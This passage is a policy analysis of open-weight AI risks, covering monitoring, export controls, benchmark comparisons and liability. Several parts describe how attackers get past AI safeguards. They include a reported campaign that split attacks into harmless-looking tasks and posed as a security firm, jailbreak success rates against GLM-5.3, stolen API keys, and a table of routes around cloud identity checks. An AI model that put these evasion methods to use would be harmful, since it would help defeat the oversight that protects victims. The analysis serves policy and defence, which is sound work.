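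Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open models without dangerous abilities as "a public good", but disputed the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so these proposals also suit its business, but the tests would apply to its own products.

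The two sides disagreed less than the publicity suggested. The letter opposed premature and sweeping restrictions, which does not rule out a narrow restriction on a model that fails a test. Its signers also wanted shared evaluation methods, but they did not say what should happen after a bad result. MacCarthy thinks the campaign "overshot its mark", since it set out to prevent a ban and may also have helped exempt open models from review.

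Researchers who think the danger is overstated make a more careful version of the industry's case. A 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford argued that governments should judge an open model by its marginal risk, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and found little evidence that this risk was large. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a compatible view in 2024 and recommended monitoring the evidence before restricting anything. Marginal risk is still a good question to ask, but both assessments were of much weaker models, before open-weight models could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network.

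### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees spent seven months on it and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. They also found that use of these models is already widespread and hard to track, that much of China's progress relies on abilities extracted from American models, and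 that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want.

The report has 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models
- a standard for tracing where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", meaning a list of the models and components inside a product
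- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- regular evaluation of Chinese models

A government can enforce a rule like the bar on federal contract work even after the weights are public, because the rule applies to contractors and utilities that the government can find and audit. The rule addresses real concerns, such as hidden flaws in a model that a power company relies on, or dependence on a supplier that later changes its terms. But it restricts lawful users of a model, not criminals. The chairmen cite attacks on several South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning South Korean banks from using Chinese models would not have stopped that attacker.

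Following the recommendation to build American open-weight models could increase the number of capable models that criminals can download. An American model would address the worry about dependence on China, and its developer could test it more thoroughly before release. But someone would still have to decide, as with any other open-weight model, which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

### A few governments hold the decision

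When companies host their models, each controls its own service, so one company's mistake does not remove another's safeguards. A law on publication gives the decision to the government of the country where the developer works. Only a few countries have developers that can train such models, but publication in any one of them makes the weights available everywhere.

Suppose three countries each have a company about to publish a dangerous model, and each government has an independent 90% chance of stopping it. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the time, at least one model's weights become public worldwide, including in any country whose government stopped its own company. If a fourth country gains a capable developer, the chance that all succeed falls to about 66%.

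Once a company in one country has published a model, officials in other countries have less reason to block a similar one, and their own companies will tell them so. An American approval law that covered only American developers could therefore leave the open-weight market to China without keeping dangerous abilities from the public. The law would still matter for models more capable than any Chinese one, because the American decision would determine when the public gets their weights.

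This gives the United States and China a reason to coordinate. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An agreement on publication would need a common test and threshold, and each government would have to trust the other to stop its own companies from violating it. Violations would be easier to detect than under most arms agreements, because a published model is visible to everyone, but by then the weights would already be out.

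Countries without a leading AI developer have little say over whether weights are published. They can fine companies, order local sites to delete files and forbid their own agencies to use a model, but their hospitals and banks are still exposed to any model whose release the developers' home governments allowed.

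## Usage policies, monitoring and restricted access

The company hosting a model can decide who uses it and for what. It lists forbidden uses in a usage policy and monitors requests to find people who break it. Sometimes it also runs a restricted access programme, offering a powerful model only to vetted users. All three measures work because every request passes through the host's computers. Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer, so the developer can only attach a licence and hope that people follow it.

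### How a hosted service catches misuse

A host that enforces its usage policy thoroughly does so in six steps.

| Step | What the host does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ties each request to an account, and the account to a person or company | A sign-up process that is hard to fake |
| Request | Receives the user's text and the model's answer | A model that runs on computers the host controls |
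| Classifier | Uses a small model to score each exchange for signs of abuse | Examples of abuse to learn from, and a threshold for raising an alarm |
| Human review | Has staff read flagged exchanges alongside the account's history | Stored logs, trained staff and permission to read customers' text |
| Ban | Closes the account | A way to recognize the same person under a new name |
| Report | Warns victims or gives evidence to the police | Records, and an authority able to act on them |

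Anthropic went through most of these steps in September 2025, according to its own report. It noticed suspicious activity on its Claude service and traced it to a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, that was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The group got past the early steps by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and claiming to be a security firm testing defenses, but Anthropic still had the logs. Over about ten days the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. A few of the break-ins had already succeeded. If the group had used a downloaded model, the model's developer would have had no logs to investigate.

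Human review matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten from people planning attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. The host can't ban a thousand honest customers every day, so its staff have to look at what else each flagged account has been doing. If the host lets the classifier block requests automatically, it will stop nine malicious requests and about a thousand honest ones. Many of the honest ones will come from security staff, who work with the same code and commands as attackers.

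Criminals often get around identity checks. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), some buy jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from other criminals. An API key is the code that lets a customer's software use an account, so a request with a stolen key appears to come from an honest customer. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where internet traffic comes from, to collect answers from American models. Banning an account doesn't stop someone who has hundreds, but it makes them spend money on new ones, and each attempt leaves a record the host can learn from.

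### What stays behind when someone downloads the weights

Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI described three protections when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, because the screening and monitoring run on Z.AI's own service.

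Those refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but an outside test of the previous model also found weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit.

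Monitoring can continue after a download, but the person running the model has to do it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organizations running the model must handle access controls, logging and policy enforcement themselves. A hospital can give each doctor an account, keep logs and discipline an employee who misuses the system. A criminal running a private copy is both the user and the operator, so nobody else monitors how the model is used.

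### Licence terms without sight of the user

A developer that publishes weights can still forbid certain uses in writing. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked how often developers do this by reading the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. A model card is the page that describes a model to potential users.

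Almost every model had a card, and 85% stated a licence, but only 106 of the 500 (21.2%) had a usage policy. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The content of a card depended mostly on the model's developer, and Meta and Google gave more safety information than most.

Many of the licences also conflict with usage policies. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models came under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which were written for ordinary software and allow almost any use. Many of these licences follow the standard definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on fields of use. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and separately forbids its use in weapons research, the licence has already permitted that use. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample and mostly used Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy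 for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences.

A policy separate from the licence also needs the user's agreement to be binding. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that the user may never have opened. Even the licence may be hard to enforce, because it relies on copyright, which protects human authorship. No court has settled whether weights, which a training process produces, qualify. If they don't, someone who breaks the licence may not be infringing copyright.

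Some developers avoid part of this problem by writing forbidden uses into their own licences, as Meta does for Llama. Custom licences of this kind covered 17.8% of the sample. They give the developer a better case in court, but the developer has to find out about the violation first. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect misuse. If a fraud gang uses a downloaded model to write fake bank messages, the developer doesn't know that the gang has the model and can't tell from the messages which model wrote them.

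Chae and colleagues recommend standard usage policies, licences designed for open-weight models that incorporate them, and a safety card that states which earlier models a new one was built from. These measures would be useful among businesses. A bank buying a chatbot could ask which model is inside and what its licence forbids, and the supplier would have a contract and a reputation to protect. The measures would not affect a user who hides their identity and expects to break the law anyway.

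### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to vetted users

In a restricted access programme, a developer decides whom to trust before giving them the model, so it has fewer users to monitor afterward. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at building exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to make a computer do what an attacker wants. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not making the model generally available. They were most worried by its ability to turn separate flaws into the components of an attack and then assemble the complete attack.

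Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic offered members $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to organizations that maintain open-source software. Those organizations had a lot of work to do because 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

The article also reports that Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. Its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Any developer that improves a model in those areas could therefore produce similar skills without intending to, and could then publish the model.

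The UK AI Security Institute confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was stronger than earlier ones, with significant gains on simulated attacks that take many steps.

It is less certain that the ability was dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. Epoch AI notes that some people consider OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That could mean Anthropic was too cautious, but it could equally mean that OpenAI's safeguards worked, since GPT-5.5 is a closed model and OpenAI can block requests and ban accounts. Either way, the launch is poor evidence about what would happen if a model with the same ability had public weights.

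### How close GLM-5.3 came

The House committees wrote in November 2026 that an American developer (Anthropic) had found a model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) comparable to Mythos Preview, which the developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Zhipu model was GLM-5.3, and Z.AI published its weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's two tests. The other results below compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, and come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

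| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in a six-hour test (ExploitGym) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
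| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |

In Anthropic's own tests, the two models are too close to separate. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance, and so could a difference of two in 100. The models may still not be equal, because tests with so few successes could miss a real difference. More tellingly, GLM-5.3 succeeded on the second test, where the previous open model, GLM-5.2, and a leading closed model from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored zero.

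GLM-5.3 also showed this ability outside the fixed tests. An Anthropic researcher gave the model a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on the task. The model found several unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Government testers in the US and Japan agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. That ranking covers only open models, so it does not by itself compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

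The evidence against parity comes mostly from comparisons with newer models and from longer attacks. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed only about half as many attack-building tasks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it unreliable for attackers as well as businesses.

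GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits can therefore fairly be called "comparable", though the direct comparison rests on Anthropic's own tests, and nobody has shown that the two models are equal at whole attacks. A slight difference between them hardly matters for the restricted access programme. Anthropic had kept the public from using a model that could build complete exploits by itself, and by the end of August anyone with suitable computers could download one. Restricting Mythos 5 still offers some protection, because no open-weight model in these tests builds attacks as well as it does.

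In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the concern about Mythos was misplaced from the start. He says most criminal groups are not held back by one difficult task, such as writing a rare exploit. They would gain more from a model they can run privately that helps a little with everything, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. If he is right, the older and weaker GLM-5.2 had already increased the risk, because criminals could use it without a host monitoring them.

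The same Axios article on GLM-5.2 gives a reason for doubt. Researchers had found many AI-made exploits and malicious programs in real attacks, but many were poor. Criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but did not yet have the skill. That was in June 2026, before GLM-5.3, and a better model can make up for some of the skill its user lacks.

### Export controls and published weights

Export controls on a hosted model also depend on someone who can refuse service. When a government issues an export directive on closed models, as happened with Anthropic's in June 2026, it can hold the developer responsible for who gets access, because the developer can check accounts and switch them off. That control is lost once weights are published, because a user abroad no longer needs anything from the developer.

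American export rules and China's proposed controls both mostly exclude what is already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws. GLM-5.3 can do both, but Z.AI published its weights seven weeks before the ministries proposed the controls.

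### The South Korean bank breaches

On 30 September 2026, news emerged of a series of attacks on South Korean banks. The attackers exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). About 25,000 were customers of Shinhan Bank, where the exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Woori and NH NongHyup found signs of attempted break-ins but no confirmed leaks.

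*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a network and work out ways in. Security firms use such tools to test their clients' defenses. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, thought it highly likely that the attackers used AI, because human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. He also warned against blaming China on the basis of the tool's language, since anyone can download and modify Chinese models. The attackers were still unidentified a week after the news broke.

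DeepSeek offers its models both through its own service and as downloads, so the DeepSeek model that reportedly powered the tool could have run on that service or elsewhere. Neither Lee nor Smalley reports whether the attacker used a host or a private copy, which matters because only a host could have seen the attack from the AI side.

| Where the model ran | Who could have seen the requests | What investigators could obtain from that company |
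|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | Account details and any stored requests |
| Another company's hosting service | That company | The same, if it keeps logs |
| A server the attacker rented | Probably nobody, though the server company knows who paid | Payment and connection records |
| The attacker's own computer | Nobody | Nothing |

The authorities linked 33 internet addresses in at least 12 countries to the attacks. These addresses show where the connections to the banks seemed to come from, but attackers commonly route connections through other people's machines, so the addresses don't settle the question. Evidence from the attacker's own equipment, or a matching account at a hosting company, could settle it.

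Even a host that saw the requests might not have stopped them. A security firm testing a bank with its permission would send much the same text, so the host would have to know whether the customer had permission. An account that probed several competing banks within a few days would look suspicious, but only to a host that reviewed the account's activity as a whole. The breaches prove neither that open weights defeated monitoring nor that monitoring would have worked. Investigators should establish as early as they can where a model ran, because a host may delete its logs.

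The damage was small by South Korean standards. A 2025 breach at the online retailer Coupang affected 33 million users. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, said the damage was smaller because the attackers went through supporting networks with weaker security instead of the banks' core systems. He also thought the attacks might have been a test before something larger.

### When filters turn defenders away

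Filters and restricted access also hinder defenders. In July 2026, commercial providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack on its own systems, and its staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

The identity step failed here more than the classifier did. The staff had a legitimate purpose but could not prove it in time. A provider could have solved this by vetting Hugging Face in advance and giving its security team an account with looser filters. Vetting during an attack would be too slow, since a defender needs the analysis within hours. A programme like Project Glasswing vets organizations beforehand, but only those it selects.

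Hugging Face was unusually well placed to manage without such a programme, because its business is AI models and it had the staff and computers to run a very large one at short notice. A regional hospital in the same position would probably have neither. If Congress adopts the House committees' recommendation to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, the hospital might also need an American open-weight model of similar ability, which the committees themselves found lacking.

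A closed developer's filter on requests to build exploits stops fewer criminals once an open-weight model can build them too, because capable criminals can download that model instead. The filter still inconveniences defenders as much as before. It also still stops people who lack the skill or the computers to run an open model, and there are probably many of them. A developer could therefore relax its filters for verified defenders first, in the areas where open models have caught up, and keep them strict for abilities that no open model has.

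## Customer checks at cloud providers and controls on chips

Someone who downloads an open-weight model no longer needs anything from its developer, but they still need a machine that can run it. Running the strongest open-weight models takes a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many users rent one from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on its computers over the internet. A government can make cloud providers find out who their customers are, and it can limit who may buy the chips used in these machines. Both controls still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but they weaken as capable models get smaller.

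### How much hardware a model needs

A computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory while the model runs, so the size of the weights determines the minimum hardware needed. Large models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's H200, a common one, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Developers often store each parameter in one or two bytes, and users can compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality.

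Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so the model needs at least ten H200 accelerators, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. That leaves about ten gigabytes for working memory, which holds the text the model is handling and grows with the text's length. The files Moonshot published take up about 1.56 terabytes and would need twelve accelerators. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a user needs two servers.

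Reported sizes for GLM-5.3 differ, so the hardware needed to run it is a more reliable guide. Saxe writes that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training the same base further, which changes the parameters' values but not their number, so eight H200s should also be enough for GLM-5.3. A version compressed to half the size would fit on four.

The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has about 21 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they need roughly 10.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes and leaves room for working memory. Millions of people own such cards for playing games, so monitoring who buys or rents unusual equipment can't identify people running this model.

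*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the average price of servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia at $350,000 to $450,000, which includes some cheaper ordinary machines. Two such servers to run Kimi K3 would cost around $800,000. A state agency or a rich criminal group could buy them, but most other people would have to rent. A user can keep part of a model in a computer's cheaper ordinary memory, but the model then answers much more slowly, which is a serious handicap in a long attack.

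The hardware barrier for any given ability is short-lived. Large open-weight models catch up with the leading models in four to seven months, and by Epoch AI's estimate, models small enough for a consumer card do so within a year. The ability is therefore public but still needs expensive machines for only about five to eight months. On that pattern, a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would run on a home computer by about April 2027. It could take longer, because Epoch's estimate covers general ability, and small models may do worse at long attacks than at ordinary questions.

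### What a customer check collects

The main American attempt to require customer checks in the cloud is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It would have applied to American companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. These companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records such as names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses used to reach the account, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had one year to set up a programme for these checks, according to Mondaq (2024).

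The Bureau wanted this because hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and quickly move to new ones. If they rent through a foreign reseller that keeps no customer records, the police may learn nothing even with a court order. In comments on an earlier notice, companies told the Bureau that providers collected no standard set of information. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, both of which a criminal can get under a false name.

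The proposal would also have required providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with hacking. According to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, and the Commerce Secretary would set the technical limits. The Secretary could also have restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers from particular countries, after finding a pattern of abuse.

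The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule, which rested on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which covered training reports and resellers' checks. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order that he signed on the last full day of his first term.

A provider can't limit checks to foreigners, because it has to ask everyone to find out who is foreign. Even then, a criminal with a stolen American identity passes as a domestic customer. A provider that doesn't collect this information in advance may have to choose between serving everyone and serving nobody. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026 to comply with an export directive, because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

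### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows which account rented a machine, who paid, which chips the machine has, how long it ran and how much data went in and out. It usually doesn't look at what the customer's software is doing, so it can't easily tell whether a rented server is running GLM-5.3 to plan a break-in or to summarise insurance claims.

The provider may notice an attack once it leaves the server, for example when the machine starts probing thousands of other networks or a victim complains. By then the customer check mainly helps the investigation, because police who trace the attack to a rented server can get a customer's name from the provider. This can deter people who expect to be traced, and it helps investigators link one attack to the next, but it rarely prevents the first attack.

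Providers could compare the files on a customer's machine with a list of known model weights, but the customer could defeat this by encrypting the files or changing the weights slightly. A provider that could reliably identify customers' models would also learn a lot about honest customers, some of whom chose a private copy to keep their data from outsiders. It would still learn little about a customer's purpose, because defenders use the same models as attackers.

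A person who wants to avoid the check has several options.

| Route | What the attacker has to pay or find | Who might still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | Roughly $400,000 for a large server, or a gaming computer for a small model | The seller of the servers, if they are expensive enough to record |
| A cloud provider in another country | A provider whose government requires no check | That provider, under its own law |
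| A stolen account | The price of someone else's login | The account's owner when the bill arrives, or the provider if usage jumps |
| A reseller | The reseller's fee | The reseller, which may keep no records |
| An underground host | A fee, and some trust in another criminal | Almost nobody outside the criminal market |

Saxe expects the last of these to become an industry in which criminals run strong open-weight models on their own machines and sell access through an API, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. That would let an amateur without a server use a model that needs eight accelerators. The underground host would still have to buy or rent the accelerators, and police who seized its machines might find records of many customers.

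Some companies that commented on the American proposal thought it would be ineffective because skilled attackers would avoid identity checks. Others warned that the power to restrict accounts would send business to foreign clouds. Both objections have merit. A check in one country will probably stop few state hackers, but it makes things harder for people with less money and fewer contacts, and there are probably many more of them. It also works better against large models than small ones. Somebody will question the bill for eight stolen accelerators running for a week, but the bill for a single cheap card might go unnoticed.

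### Sites that distribute weights and companies that host them

People usually download open-weight models from Hugging Face or a similar site. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, so size alone won't stop anyone with fast internet. The site can record the account or internet address used for the download, but its operators can't know what the person will do with the model.

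A site could refuse to host a model that failed a safety test, or make people apply before downloading it. It could also remove versions that others have altered to stop refusing requests. Removing them would affect amateurs most, since a skilled team can make the same changes itself. These restrictions work best when the site imposes them from the first day. Once many people have a file, any of them can post it elsewhere, as someone did with Meta's first Llama model.

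Companies that host open-weight models and sell access through an API can do much more, because they receive the text of every request. Some choose not to, such as the host on which Agarwal tested Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter. If only one host is careful, it mainly protects its own reputation, because a customer it bans can go to another host.

The 2024 proposal would probably have missed these hosts. It covered services that let customers run software "that is not predefined", in Morrison Foerster's description, and a company that sells answers from a model it has already installed doesn't offer that. Commenters had disagreed about whether to include such higher-level services. As proposed, the rule would have required companies that see only the rented machine to check customers' identities, but probably not companies that can read the requests.

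A better-designed check could start with the companies that host the models. They could ask for a verified identity only from customers who send a large volume of requests or repeatedly ask for working attacks. Criminals who can run a model themselves would then switch to private copies, and those without their own hardware would have to rent it from a cloud provider, where a second check could apply. Either check is easier to avoid without the other.

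### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rules on chips apply a narrower test to customers, based on which country they or their owners come from. Until 2026, American export law mostly did not cover rented computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that selling computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to its export rules. A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

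On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to change this, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later changes, such as when a data centre built for European customers starts serving a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

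The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies based in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt too.

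Data centres and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Such investigations can be slow. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the criminal inquiry was still open when the new rule came out.

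The rule's threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) makes it clear that the Bureau aimed the rule at companies training advanced models. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the H200 in a class of chips below 21,000 TPP, so a Chinese company could still use at least 571 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 21,000) in an overseas data centre without triggering the licence requirement. That is enough to run 71 copies of GLM-5.2 at the same time.

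The rule, however, leaves little room to train a very large model from scratch in one overseas data centre. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At this rate, 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, would take about a year, and 10^26 would take more than ten. Improving an existing model takes less computation. Two months at the same rate would provide about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which might or might not be enough for an upgrade like the one that produced GLM-5.3.

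### Where export controls still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, where few suppliers control something that everyone needs. The number of chips required supports this for training, since training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips for months, and a handful of firms design and make them. The same control would not work for running a published model, which takes one to sixteen chips, because too many people can supply that many.

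Lowering the threshold to catch attackers would be impractical, because at eight H200s it would also cover small research laboratories and regional banks, and officials would have to review an enormous number of transactions. The new rule also depends on the customer's nationality, which is a poor indicator of misuse. Under it, an American host needs no licence to run Kimi K3 on American chips for an American customer, and a criminal gang in a country that isn't under embargo can still rent eight accelerators.

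Even for training, the control is incomplete. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 750,000 chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of that gap comes from ordinary servers and from goods that lawfully pass through other countries, so the estimate also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the actual number of chips to make no difference to Chinese developers.

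In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing loopholes. At least one large loophole remains. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A customer could also divide its work among several data centres, each below the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, so this works only if the sites are not linked, which would hamper a single large training run much more than many smaller experiments.

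Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, in response, Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If this continues, Chinese developers will have less computing power for their next models, which could lengthen the lag. The rule does nothing about GLM-5.3 or any other model already published.

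A chip shortage could also encourage openness. A Chinese company that can't rent enough accelerators abroad to serve foreign customers may have more reason to publish its weights and let other companies run the model. The developer would keep its influence and save the cost of the machines, but its own filters would no longer screen users' requests. Washington removed the control-list entry for AI model weights in the same rule that formally scrapped the Biden administration's unenforced framework for AI exports. American export controls now concentrate on chips, while China's proposed controls would cover some weights before publication.

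## Liability of developers, hosts and users

Customer checks and chip controls apply before any harm occurs, while liability applies afterward, when a victim sues. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told Congress that liability compensates victims and encourages safer design. It expects existing law to work well for AI in some respects, but to penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated in others.

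If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm, a developer that would have to pay for all of the harm will take it. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will not, because the precaution would save it only $500,000. Public weights reduce the amount a developer expects to pay, because they make victims less likely to win their claims.

### A fraud, element by element

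Suppose a stranger modifies an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then posts the result online. A gang downloads it and uses it to write to a pensioner, posing as her bank, and she transfers $40,000. She sues the model's original developer for negligence, the usual claim for carelessness in English-speaking countries. She has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss.

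Duty means the developer had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like the pensioner. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, but they are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime unless their relationship gave the first a chance to prevent it. The host of a closed model has the gang as a customer, but the developer of a downloaded model has never dealt with the gang or the pensioner.

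To show that the developer breached its duty of care, the pensioner has to name a precaution it should have taken, and few would have helped her. Filtering the training data can't remove the ability to write a convincing letter, and the stranger undid the refusal training. The remaining precaution was not to publish the model, but a court may not find it careless to publish a model that writes good letters.

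The pensioner has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. This includes showing that the gang used this model, although nothing in the messages may reveal it. The developer can reply that the gang would otherwise have used a rival's model, which is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over publication. It can also point out that two strangers made deliberate choices between the publication and the loss. Courts sometimes treat such choices as breaking the chain of causation, though less readily when the risk of those choices is what made the original act careless.

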